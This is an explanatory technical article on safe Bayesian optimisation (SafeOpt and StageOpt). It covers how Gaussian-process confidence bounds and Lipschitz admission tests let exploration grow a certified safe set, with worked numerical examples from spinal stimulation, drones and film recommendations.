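# Enlarging a safe operating region by staged exploration under high-probability safety bounds

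## The problem of learning what is safe without doing anything unsafe

Safe exploration is a problem in machine learning and control engineering. A system has to learn which settings, states or tasks are safe, but it can learn this only by trying them, and some of them cause harm. Engineers face this problem when they tune a robot's controller on the robot itself or look for the operating limits of a gas turbine.

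Doctors face this problem when they choose how to stimulate the spinal cord through an implanted electrode array. A good pattern of stimulation can help a person with a spinal cord injury regain some movement, but bad patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) looked for the pattern that best restored gripping in a tetraplegic patient with a 32-channel array. The physicians could not try patterns at random, but they had a few well-studied therapies to start from and could reasonably guess that a pattern very similar to a tolerable one would also be tolerable. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later clinical experiment that began similarly, with 132 trials of parameters already in ordinary therapeutic use before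 an algorithm recommended any of its own.

These experiments start inside a small region known to be safe and test something new only when the evidence so far shows, with high probability, that it also meets the safety limit.

The *safety function* g(x) is a quantity measured at setting x, such as the patient's comfort, and the *threshold* h is the level it must not fall below. The *safe operating region* is the set of all settings with g(x) ≥ h, and its extent is unknown at the start. The *seed set* contains the settings assumed safe before any exploration. The *safe set* contains the settings certified as safe from the evidence so far, so it begins as the seed set and grows. Because the evidence is noisy, the certification can be wrong, and the *failure allowance* δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails at any time in the run.

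The safety bounds apply only to the measured quantity. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested the SafeOpt algorithm on recordings from rats with spinal injuries, using muscle activity in the lower limbs as the safety function. Pain was part of the reason for having a threshold, but the threshold applied to the muscle response, so a setting that produced a strong response and also caused pain would have counted as safe.

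### Why a safe start and some regularity are both necessary

Sui and colleagues call the task "clearly a hopeless" one without assumptions about the safety function g. If g could be anything, there would be no way to know whether the first trial was safe. The seed set removes this uncertainty by bringing in knowledge from outside the algorithm, such as clinical experience, an existing controller, or a cautious default. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still lists an initial safe set of parameters as a key assumption of the whole family of methods.

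Besides a safe starting point, the method needs some regularity, meaning a limit on how much g can differ between nearby points. Suppose the doctors knew exactly how comfortable the patient was at every seed setting. If comfort could jump arbitrarily from one setting to the next, they would still know nothing about any other setting, and each new trial would be as much of a gamble as the last.

These two assumptions also determine how far exploration can go. If an unsafe gap separates the seed set from the safe region containing the best setting, the algorithm may never reach that setting.

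### A small picture in numbers

In an invented example, the setting is a stimulation current in milliamps (mA), g is a comfort score from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 4. The seed set contains only 2 mA, at which the patient reports a score of 7.

The simplest form of regularity is a *Lipschitz constant*, the most a function can change per unit of distance. Suppose comfort can change by at most 3 points per mA. A score of 7 at 2 mA then guarantees at least 7 − 3 = 4 at both 1 and 3 mA, so every current in that range is known to be safe before anybody tries it. If the report of 7 might be off by half a point, the guaranteed score at 2 mA is only 6.5, and the upper end of the safe set drops to about 2.83 mA.

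A *Gaussian process* supports the same kind of inference statistically. It models an unknown function by giving an estimate and a standard deviation, which measures uncertainty, at every point. Its *kernel* is a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. The *lower confidence bound* is the estimate minus two standard deviations, a value that the true score exceeds with high probability. Suppose that before any measurement the estimate is 4 everywhere with a standard deviation of 2, and that the kernel gives two currents d mA apart a correlation of exp(−d²/2). One exact reading of 7 at 2 mA then changes the estimates and bounds as follows.

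| Current | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound | Certified (bound ≥ 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 | yes |
| 2.5 mA | 6.65 | 0.94 | 4.77 | yes |
| 3.0 mA | 5.82 | 1.59 | 2.64 | no |
| 4.0 mA | 4.41 | 1.98 | 0.44 | no |

At 3 mA the estimate is well above the threshold, but the current still fails because the uncertainty is too large. Without the reading at 2 mA, the bound would be 0 everywhere and no current would pass. Sui and colleagues give this as the reason for supplying a seed set in addition to the model.

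The number of standard deviations to subtract depends on the *RKHS norm* of the true function, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that can be built from a kernel.) With exact readings, the error of the estimate at any point is at most this norm times the standard deviation there, so subtracting two standard deviations is justified if the norm is at most 2. Assuming this limit rules out some sharp drops in advance. When comfort is measured as its distance from 4, the simplest curve that passes through 7 at 2 mA and then drifts back towards 4 has a norm of 1.5, while any curve that passes through 7 at 2 mA and falls to 1 at 2.5 mA has a norm of at least 6.2. Noisy readings require a larger multiplier.

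Someone has to supply the limit on the norm as an input. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports no practically relevant example of anyone deriving such a limit from realistic prior knowledge. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, still describe a tight bound as "notoriously difficult" to obtain.

### Four guarantees that share one vocabulary

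"Safe with high probability" can mean several things. The table compares four guarantees for a run of 100 trials and a figure of 5 per cent.

| Guarantee | Formal statement | What it still permits in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | P(g(x) ≥ h in every trial) ≥ 0.95 | A 5 per cent chance of a run with violations, however many |
| Single trial | P(g(x) ≥ h) ≥ 0.95, for each trial separately | At least one violation in 99.4 per cent of runs, if each trial fails independently 5 per cent of the time |
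| Average rate | Expected share of violations ≤ 0.05 | Five violations on average, bunched or spread out |
| Deterministic | g(x) ≥ h in every trial | None, so long as the assumptions hold |

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a run stays at or above the safety threshold, however long the run. If a run does violate the threshold, the guarantee doesn't limit how often or how far trials can fall below it.

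A single-trial guarantee is far weaker than one that covers all trials together. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses a safety probability of 0.977 per point in its experiments, which is again the two-standard-deviation rule. If 100 points each had that probability of being safe, independently of one another, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 10 per cent. The same paper points out that even the 0.977 is doubtful, because it applies to a point drawn at random. An exploring algorithm picks points for the information they offer, and those points may be riskier.

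Dividing the allowed failure probability among the trials extends a single-trial guarantee to the whole run. The probability of any failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for each trial, so if each of N trials fails with probability at most δ/N, the whole run fails with probability at most δ. However, a smaller allowance per trial makes exploration more cautious. Sui and colleagues compared their method with a rival that guaranteed only single-trial safety, and gave the rival an allowance of 0.1 divided by the number of trials, or 0.001 per trial for a run of 100. The rival then had to explore so cautiously that it never found the best point.

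An average-rate guarantee allows violations to continue at a limited rate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user declare a *risk tolerance* α, the highest average rate of violations the user accepts, and keeps the expected loss of a new policy (a way of choosing actions) below it. This is a sensible target for one of the paper's applications, limiting false claims in answers to medical questions, where single errors are tolerable if they are rare enough, but it would be a poor one for a turbine that a single violation can wreck.

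An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which each step to the left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and a step to the right ends the episode. Under a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About one episode in six ends with no damage, and about as many end with 10 units or more. Under a hard limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode.

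*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number for a whole run to at most 0.05 therefore gives a whole-run guarantee at 95 per cent. Over 100 trials, that means an average of 0.0005 violations per trial, a hundred times stricter than the 0.05 in the table. The whole-run guarantee does not imply this limit on expected violations, because a system that violates the safety limit in all 100 trials of one run in twenty, and never otherwise, meets the guarantee but averages five violations per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that, for robots, a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected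 cumulative cost.

A deterministic safety guarantee replaces the allowed failure probability δ with stronger assumptions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) derives such a guarantee from a known Lipschitz bound and a known bound on the measurement noise, as in the calculation that gave 2.83 mA. The guarantee can fail if either bound is wrong. If the patient's comfort can actually fall by 6 points per mA, a setting at the edge of the supposedly certain safe set could have a true score of 2.

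### Where the rule came from

Early work concerned systems that move from state to state, where an action that does no immediate harm can lead to serious damage ten steps later. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) studied a simulated gas turbine whose combustion chamber begins to hum at high output and can suffer damage. Many of the turbine's states had acceptable immediate rewards but led inevitably to damage. Their method combined a learned safety function, which estimates the worst reward to come; a *backup policy*, which is a trusted controller that can return the system to the safe set; and exploration outward from a safe starting state, level by level. They left open how to estimate the safety function's error, a gap that the later statistical bounds fill.

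In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined an exploration policy as safe if the system can return to its starting state with a chosen probability whenever it is recalled. They write δ for this probability of *success*, the reverse of the usage here. They also found that safe exploration usually requires correlated beliefs about different states, because the system must learn about a state before visiting it. This requirement is a form of the regularity assumption.

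Two 2015 papers introduced Gaussian processes to this problem. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) aimed to model combustion engines and turbines from few measurements without entering critical regions, and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. The second paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, addressed optimisation, the search for the best setting. Its designers deliberately left out state transitions, so one trial does not affect which trials are possible next, and the algorithm need not ensure a way back to a safe state. This made the algorithm simpler and its guarantees stronger.

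A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited research agenda, included safe exploration among its problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. It argues that larger systems need a principled method. The programmer of a robot helicopter can hard-code a rule to climb when the ground is near, because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but nobody can list in advance every way an agent running a power grid could fail. One remedy the paper lists is "bounded exploration", which lets an agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm. For example, a quadcopter can explore freely when it is high enough that a human or another policy has time to rescue it.

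## How trials certify new points as safe

Bounded exploration relies on a designer to mark out the harmless region in advance. SafeOpt starts from such a region, called the seed set, and recalculates the safe region after every trial. In each round, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process to all the readings so far and computes an interval for the safety function g at every setting. It uses the lower ends of these intervals to certify new settings as safe, then tries one certified setting and takes a noisy reading. The settings must form a finite list, so users have to divide any continuous range into steps first.

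In the 2015 version, the algorithm also tries to maximise g. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates the performance score from the safety function. A drone's controller can then have one performance score and several safety functions, and a setting has to pass the safety test for each function. One safety function is enough to show how the test works.

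### From readings to an interval

After t trials at settings x₁, …, xₜ, the algorithm has a list of readings yₜ. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance that the model assumes between g(x) and g(x′). Kₜ is the table of kernel values for every pair of tried settings, and kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between a setting x and each tried one. The model assumes noise of variance λ, and I is the identity matrix. If g is measured from a baseline, so that the estimate before any trial is zero, the estimate and variance at x are

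μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any trial, and falls by the amount the trials account for. The readings do not appear in the variance formula, so the model's uncertainty depends on where the trials took place and not on their results.

In the stimulation example, an exact reading of 7 at 2 mA gave a lower confidence bound of 4.77 at 2.5 mA. If readings have a standard deviation of half a point, one reading of 7 gives a bound of 4.43 at 2.5 mA, and a second reading of 7 raises it to 4.59. Further readings of 7 at 2 mA bring the bound closer to 4.77 but never above it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the half milliamp between the two currents. To learn more about 2.5 mA, the doctors have to try a current nearer to it.

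SafeOpt turns the estimate into an interval by going βₜ standard deviations either way:

Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)]

The algorithm keeps the overlap of all the intervals so far, Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x). The starting interval C₀(x) runs from h upwards for settings in the seed set and covers all real numbers elsewhere. The lower end of Cₜ(x) is the lower confidence bound ℓₜ(x), and the upper end is uₜ(x).

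The algorithm keeps only the overlap between each new interval and the earlier ones because βₜ grows during the run, which can make a new interval wider than the previous one despite the extra reading. Without this step, a setting could pass the test in one round and fail it in the next. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) gives this reason for the step, since its algorithm requires a safe set that never shrinks. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) builds its intervals the same way.

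Taking the overlap of the intervals does not reduce confidence, because if every interval contains the true value, so does their overlap. If the overlap is empty at any setting, at least one interval was wrong, either by chance, which δ allows for, or because an assumption is false.

### How many standard deviations to subtract

The multiplier used in StageOpt, the 2018 algorithm from the gripping experiment, is

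βₜ = B + σ√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Sui and colleagues took the formula from a theorem in Chowdhury and Gopalan's *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017). B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of g, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The constant σ describes the measurement noise, whereas σₜ(x) is the model's standard deviation at x. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian* with constant σ, which means roughly that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any zero-mean noise that always stays between −σ and σ meets this condition.

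The remaining symbol, γₜ₋₁, is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any t − 1 trials could reveal about g under the model. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of t − 1 trials, where K is the kernel table for those trials. Suppose k(x, x) and λ both equal 1 and there are 100 trials. If all settings are perfectly correlated, there is only one number to learn, and γ is ½ ln 101, or about 2.3. With three unrelated settings γ is about 5.3, and with a hundred it is about 34.7.

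A smooth function over many settings behaves more like the small cases. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, showed that for the squared exponential kernel, the bell-shaped kernel from the stimulation example, γ grows no faster than about (ln T)^(d+1) over T trials with d adjustable quantities. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, their upper bound on γ grows as a power of T. A rougher function leaves more to learn, so the intervals have to be wider.

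With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 5.3 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 6.3. Making the allowed failure probability δ a hundred times smaller, at 0.0005, raises the multiplier by only one standard deviation, to 7.3, while doubling B adds two. The width of the interval therefore depends heavily on B, the one input that users can hardly ever derive, and the safety guarantee is void if B is too small.

The 2015 SafeOpt paper used an earlier and much looser multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues. Its interval is μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), with

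βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ)

In this formula B limits the *square* of the norm, so a norm of 2 means B = 4. With t = 100 and the other numbers as before, the interval extends about 840 standard deviations each way instead of 6.3. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, n readings at one setting reduce the model's standard deviation there to 1/√(n + 1). Narrowing the interval to ±1 would then take about 39 readings with the newer multiplier and about 700,000 with the older one, even if neither grew as readings were added.

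The two meanings of B are easy to confuse. The StageOpt paper prints the condition ‖g‖² ≤ B beside the newer formula, but the theorem it cites requires ‖g‖ ≤ B. Using the squared norm makes the interval wider than necessary when the norm is above 1 and too narrow when it is below 1. For example, a function with norm 0.5 has a squared norm of 0.25, so setting B to 0.25 halves an allowance that should be 0.5.

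A further saving comes from replacing the maximum information gain with the information that the actual trials provided. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived a multiplier of this kind. When the model's noise variance is 1, it is

B + σ√(ln det(I + Kₜ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

A computer can evaluate this directly from the settings tried so far. If all 100 trials were at one setting, the multiplier would be 5.3 instead of 6.3. Researchers are still studying how much further the intervals could shrink. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) keeps the assumption of a known B and studies the minimax width, the narrowest that valid intervals can be in the worst case.

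### Why one bound has to cover every setting and every round

An interval that is right 95 per cent of the time at one setting chosen in advance gives too little protection, because the algorithm uses the intervals to choose settings. Suppose 1,000 settings lie just below the safety threshold, and the lower bound at each has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the true value. On average, 23 of these bounds will be too high. The algorithm selects settings with high lower bounds, so it will tend to choose the ones with these errors, and each new round gives it another chance to do so.

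The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the settings as well as the trials. Srinivas and colleagues did this for a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process itself. They gave round t a share δ/πₜ, with πₜ = π²t²/6, so that the shares add up to δ over infinitely many rounds. They then split each share equally among the |D| settings on the list. The resulting bounds lie √(2 ln(|D|πₜ/δ)) standard deviations from the mean. For 1,000 settings and δ = 0.05, this is 4.6 standard deviations in the first round and 6.3 in the hundredth.

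*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) divides δ among the rounds in the same way. It covers a continuous range of settings by proving the bound on a fine grid and adding an allowance for each setting's distance from the nearest grid point.

Chowdhury and Gopalan avoided dividing δ at all. In the simplest case of their proof, with λ = 1, the error of the estimate at x has two parts. The first is at most Bσₜ(x) and arises because the readings do not determine g completely. The second is at most Nₜσₜ(x) and comes from noise. Nₜ measures the accumulated noise and is the same for every x, so one limit on it covers all settings.

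To cover all rounds, the proof uses a quantity, constructed from the noise, that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, over any number of rounds. Nₜ can exceed the second term of the multiplier only if this quantity has reached 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, Nₜ never exceeds that term.

The probability in this theorem is over the noise only. The function g is fixed and unknown, and the Gaussian process serves only to calculate intervals. Its noise variance λ does not have to match the real noise, since the theorem always sets it slightly above 1. The two versions of the guarantee also apply to different functions. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, because such draws are rougher than functions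 with a finite norm. Someone who assumes g was drawn this way therefore cannot supply any B over a continuous range of settings.

A weaker bound gives a weaker guarantee even if the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Tokmak and colleagues modelled their algorithm and its safe sets on SafeOpt, but their theorem guarantees safety for each iteration separately, not for the whole run.

### The admission test

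SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ in round t if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings and L is the Lipschitz constant of g. The left-hand side is the lowest value that g could have at x′, given that it is at least ℓₜ(x) at x and can fall by at most L per unit of distance. The test needs no reading at x′. The margin ℓₜ(x) − h, divided by L, is the distance that x can certify in every direction.

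In an invented example, the settings are positions on a dial, with h = 0 and L = 0.5 per unit. The true safety function, which the algorithm does not know, is g(x) = 0.35(7 − x) in the region of interest, so settings up to 7 are safe. The seed set contains only x = 2. After some readings at 2, the lower bound there is 1.5, which certifies every setting up to 2 + 1.5/0.5 = 5. The algorithm then takes readings at 5, the new edge, and repeats the calculation.

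| Setting tried | True value | Lower bound | Distance certified | New edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 6.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The distance between points need not be physical. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film recommendations. They described each film by 20 numbers extracted from other people's ratings, and counted a recommendation as safe if the user's rating reached a threshold, the average of all ratings. For one user, the seed set contained only *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, which included *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold. A standard algorithm without an admission test chose *So I Married an Axe Murderer* as its fourth recommendation, which the user had rated below the threshold. Across all users, SafeOpt also made unsafe recommendations,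 but very rarely.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the test to pairs of targets given to a policy, one for reward and one for safety cost. The policy's behavior depends on the pair it receives. The inequality is reversed because high cost is bad. A new pair is certified as safe if the *upper* bound on the cost of an already certified pair, plus L times the distance between the two pairs, is at most the permitted cost.

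### Leaving out the Lipschitz constant

Users often have no reliable value for L. An overestimate makes the steps needlessly short, while an underestimate can cause the test to certify unsafe settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore used only the Gaussian process and certified x′ whenever its own lower bound satisfied ℓₜ(x′) ≥ h. The safe set is the seed set plus all such settings. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the same test. Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the overlap of successive intervals, so a setting can lose its certificate in this version.

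This version still assumes a limit on how fast g can change, but the limit comes from the kernel and B. Chowdhury and Gopalan note that g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most the norm of g times a distance between x and x′ that depends only on the kernel. For a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale l, that distance is at most d(x, x′)/l, so B/l is a valid Lipschitz constant. With B = 2 and a length scale of one unit, this constant is 2, four times the L of 0.5 in the worked example. Someone who knows from physics that the true L is 0.5 can therefore take longer steps by using that value.

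The 2015 paper describes a version that combines the two tests, certifying a setting if it passes either one. This version expands the safe region more aggressively and depends less on the choice of L, but its theoretical limit on the number of trials is worse.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the model-only test on a quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways and hold its position. The algorithm could adjust two controller parameters, each between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive values certain to cause a crash. Starting from a stable but poor controller, it carried out 30 experiments and never fell below the performance threshold. It used a constant multiplier of 2 instead of the formula for β. The researchers say that this roughly limits the probability of failure per iteration. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can work on a real machine,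 but it does not test the theorem about the whole run.

### Why every certified setting is safe

A SafeOpt run is *good* if every interval contains the true value of g, at every setting and in every round. The choice of β makes a run good with probability at least 1 − δ. In a good run, every setting in every safe set is safe, so SafeOpt tries only safe settings.

The proof goes by induction on the rounds. The seed set is safe by assumption. Suppose the safe set of round t − 1 contains only safe settings, and x′ enters in round t. Then some x in the earlier safe set passed the admission test for x′, and so

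h ≤ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′)

The first inequality is the admission test. The second holds because in a good run the lower bound never exceeds the true value, and the third follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant. Hence g(x′) ≥ h. The algorithm tries only certified settings, so every trial in a good run is safe. For the model-only test, the argument is just h ≤ ℓₜ(x′) ≤ g(x′).

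The probability of certifying any unsafe point is at most δ over the whole run, however many times the region expands. Every expansion relies on the safety bounds holding throughout the run, so the same guarantee covers the fiftieth expansion and the first.

The inequalities also require only that the lower bound at x is correct, not that x itself is safe. The algorithm takes its first readings in the seed set, which also enters the intervals through C₀, where the lower bound at every seed setting is h or above. If a doctor wrongly includes a painful stimulation pattern in the seed set, that pattern therefore stays certified however bad its readings are, unless the overlap of its intervals becomes empty.

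The proof also assumes that g does not change during the run. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their clinical work therefore assumed patients' condition and response to stimulation did not improve over time. Rehabilitation aims to produce that improvement. If comfort falls as sensation returns, old readings may certify a pattern that is no longer tolerable.

### Expanders

Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since an algorithm that repeated the seed setting for ever would never violate the threshold. To make progress, SafeOpt has to find the certified settings where another reading might enlarge the safe set. These are the *expanders*. A certified setting x is an expander if at least one uncertified setting x′ satisfies

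uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This test replaces the lower bound in the admission test with the upper bound. It identifies the settings where a trial could certify a new point as safe if the true value there is as high as the upper bound.

In the worked example, suppose the interval at x = 2 runs from 1.5 to 2.0. The lower end certifies settings up to 5, but a true value of 2.0 would certify settings up to 6, so x = 2 is an expander. Once readings at 5 and 6.2 have moved the edge to 6.6, x = 2 is no longer an expander, because even the upper end of its interval would certify no new settings.

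The model-only version has no L to put into this formula, so StageOpt's version adds an imaginary reading equal to uₜ(x) to the data and recalculates the Gaussian process. If the lower bound at some uncertified setting then reaches the threshold, x is an expander. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that this can add a lot of computation, because the algorithm must repeat the calculation for each candidate.

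### The reachable safe set

How far exploration can go depends on how accurately the algorithm can measure g. If it can learn g only to within an error of ε, the settings that one round of expansion could add to a set S are given by the *reachability operator*:

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x′ : g(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S}

Applying the operator again to the result gives the settings reachable within two expansions, and so on. The set eventually stops growing because the list of settings is finite. This final set, written R̄ε(S₀) for a seed set S₀, is the reachable safe set. Sui and colleagues use it as their benchmark instead of the whole safe operating region, because no algorithm that relies on L and measures to within ε could certify anything outside it.

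The steps in the worked example shrink because the margin above the threshold shrinks. If g were known exactly, each step would cover g(x)/L, which here is 70 per cent of the remaining distance to the true edge at 7. The edge of the safe set would move from 2 to 5.5, then 6.55, then about 6.87, but never reach 7. With an overcautious L of 1 instead of 0.5, each step would cover only 35 per cent of the remaining distance.

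Measurement error stops the expansion earlier. With ε = 0.1, a setting whose true value is 0.1 has no usable margin. g falls to 0.1 at about 6.71, so the algorithm never certifies anything beyond that, although everything up to 7 is safe. If the dial's settings are 0.1 apart, expansion ends even earlier, at 6.6, because the margin there allows a step of only 0.08.

Steps nearer the edge also need more data. The interval must be narrower than the margin to certify anything new, and halving its width takes roughly four times as many readings. The true margin is 0.28 at 6.2 and 0.14 at 6.6, so the later step is shorter and needs about four times as many readings.

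### Safe regions beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose that in the same example g stays below zero between 7 and 9 and then rises to its highest value at 15. The settings around 15 are safe and include the best one on the dial, but SafeOpt will never certify any of them from a seed at 2.

If x is a certified setting and z is an unsafe one, the Lipschitz constant ensures that g(x) − L·d(x, z) ≤ g(z) < h. So x cannot certify z, or any setting at least as far from x as z is. On a dial, every setting beyond an unsafe gap is farther from x than the gap itself, so x cannot certify it, however narrow the gap or accurate the readings.

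When there are several adjustable quantities, the settings that a trial at x can certify lie in a ball around x that contains no unsafe points. A chain of such balls can go around an unsafe area if there is a safe path, but it can never leave the connected safe region where it started. The seed set therefore determines which region the algorithm explores, so a doctor who suspects there is a second tolerable range of stimulation has to supply a safe starting point inside it.

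The model-only test does not have this strict barrier. If the kernel restricts g to a straight line, for example, a few readings in one place reveal much about g at distant settings. But with the squared exponential kernel, the assumed correlation falls to about 0.0003 at a distance of four length scales, so the lower bound soon returns to its pre-trial value as distance from the readings grows. Some methods reach separated regions by relaxing the test. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* admits settings by their upper bound and guarantees only a chosen probability of safety at each step.

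### How many trials it takes to reach the limit

Sui and colleagues proved that expansion reaches the limit set by ε after finitely many trials. In the StageOpt version with one safety function, let t* be the first round for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

where β and γ take their values at round t*, C₁ = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²), and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and by round t* the safe set contains all of R̄ε(S₀).

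During a stretch of trials in which the safe set does not grow, no new expanders appear, because the upper bounds can only fall. StageOpt always tries the expander with the widest interval, and after n such trials that width is at most β√(C₁γ/n). It therefore falls to ε after about C₁β²γ/ε² trials. If R̄ε(S₀) still contained an uncertified setting at that point, some expander would have a lower bound high enough to certify a new setting, and the safe set would grow. Each growth adds at least one setting, and in a good run the safe set stays within R̄₀(S₀), so the number of such stretches is limited. Multiplying that number by the length of each stretch gives the theorem.

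Because of the ε², measuring twice as accurately takes at least four times as many trials. The limit also depends on the number of settings, so halving the dial's step size roughly doubles it, even though the function is no harder to learn.

The limit is far too loose for planning an experiment. With 50 reachable settings, ε = 0.5, σ = 1, and the earlier values β = 6.3 and γ = 5.3, t* would be about half a million even if β and γ grew no further. But in the gripping experiment, the physicians were confident that StageOpt had reached the patient's whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. The difference arises partly because the proof allows for the slowest possible progress, in which every expansion adds a single setting and the next one starts from scratch. In the worked example, the first expansion alone covered three-fifths of the distance to the true edge.

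## The order of exploration and when to stop

The admission test determines which settings an algorithm may try. The order in which the algorithm tries them affects how many trials a run needs and how many of those trials fall close to the safety limit. The safety guarantee holds for any order, because the theorem covers any sequence of certified settings.

Researchers use the word "stage" in two senses. In the convergence proofs, a stage is a series of trials during which evidence accumulates but the safe set stays the same. It ends when a new setting passes the admission test. In the dial example, the readings at 2 made up one stage and the readings at 5 the next. In the name StageOpt, a stage is one of two parts of the whole run. The algorithm enlarges the safe set in the first part and looks for the best setting inside it in the second. Sui and colleagues also call these parts phases,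 which avoids confusing the two senses.

### StageOpt's two phases

In the expansion phase, StageOpt ignores performance. Each round it lists the expanders and tries the one with the widest confidence interval:

xₜ = argmax wₜⁱ(x) over all expanders x and safety functions i, where wₜⁱ(x) = uₜⁱ(x) − ℓₜⁱ(x)

The phase ends when the widest of these intervals is narrower than the accuracy ε. By then, in a good run, the safe set contains the whole reachable safe set for that accuracy.

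The algorithm can still stop short of a safe setting. On the dial, the true value at 6.6 is 0.14, and certifying 6.7 requires a lower bound of at least 0.05 there. With ε = 0.1, an interval from 0.045 to 0.144 at 6.6 would be narrow enough to end the phase, but its lower bound would be too low to certify 6.7.

In the optimisation phase, StageOpt tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance:

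xₜ = argmax μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x) over all x in the safe set

Here μ and σ come from a separate model of the performance function. The rule favours settings with high predicted performance and settings where the prediction is uncertain. Other optimisers would also work, since the safe set already excludes any setting that has not been certified as safe.

A run of T trials therefore splits into T₀ trials for expansion and T₁ for optimisation. In theory, T₀ is the t* of the expansion theorem, and T₁ is the smallest Y for which

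(4√2/√Y) · (B√γ + σ√(2γ(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ

where ζ is the permitted shortfall from the best performance in the region, γ takes its value after Y trials, and the other symbols now describe the performance function. With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 5.3 and δ = 0.05, the numbers that put t* at about half a million, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a Y of about 27,000. Nearly all of the guaranteed cost comes from expansion.

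Since nobody can plan an experiment with such horizons, Sui and colleagues used a simpler rule in their synthetic tests, ending expansion when the safe set had not grown for 10 rounds or after 80 rounds in total. This rule can stop too soon, because the safe set may need more than 10 rounds of readings before it can grow again. If 5 readings were enough at 6.2 on the dial, the step from 6.6 would need about 20, and the rule would end expansion after only 10. Stopping early leaves safe settings undiscovered but does not reduce safety. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, engineers commonly fix the number of trials in advance or stop when performance has improved enough.

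### SafeOpt's mixture of expansion and optimisation

SafeOpt both enlarges the safe region and searches for the best setting throughout the run. Alongside the expanders, it lists the *potential maximisers*, the certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It then tries whichever setting on either list has the widest interval, and it can stop when all of these intervals are narrow enough.

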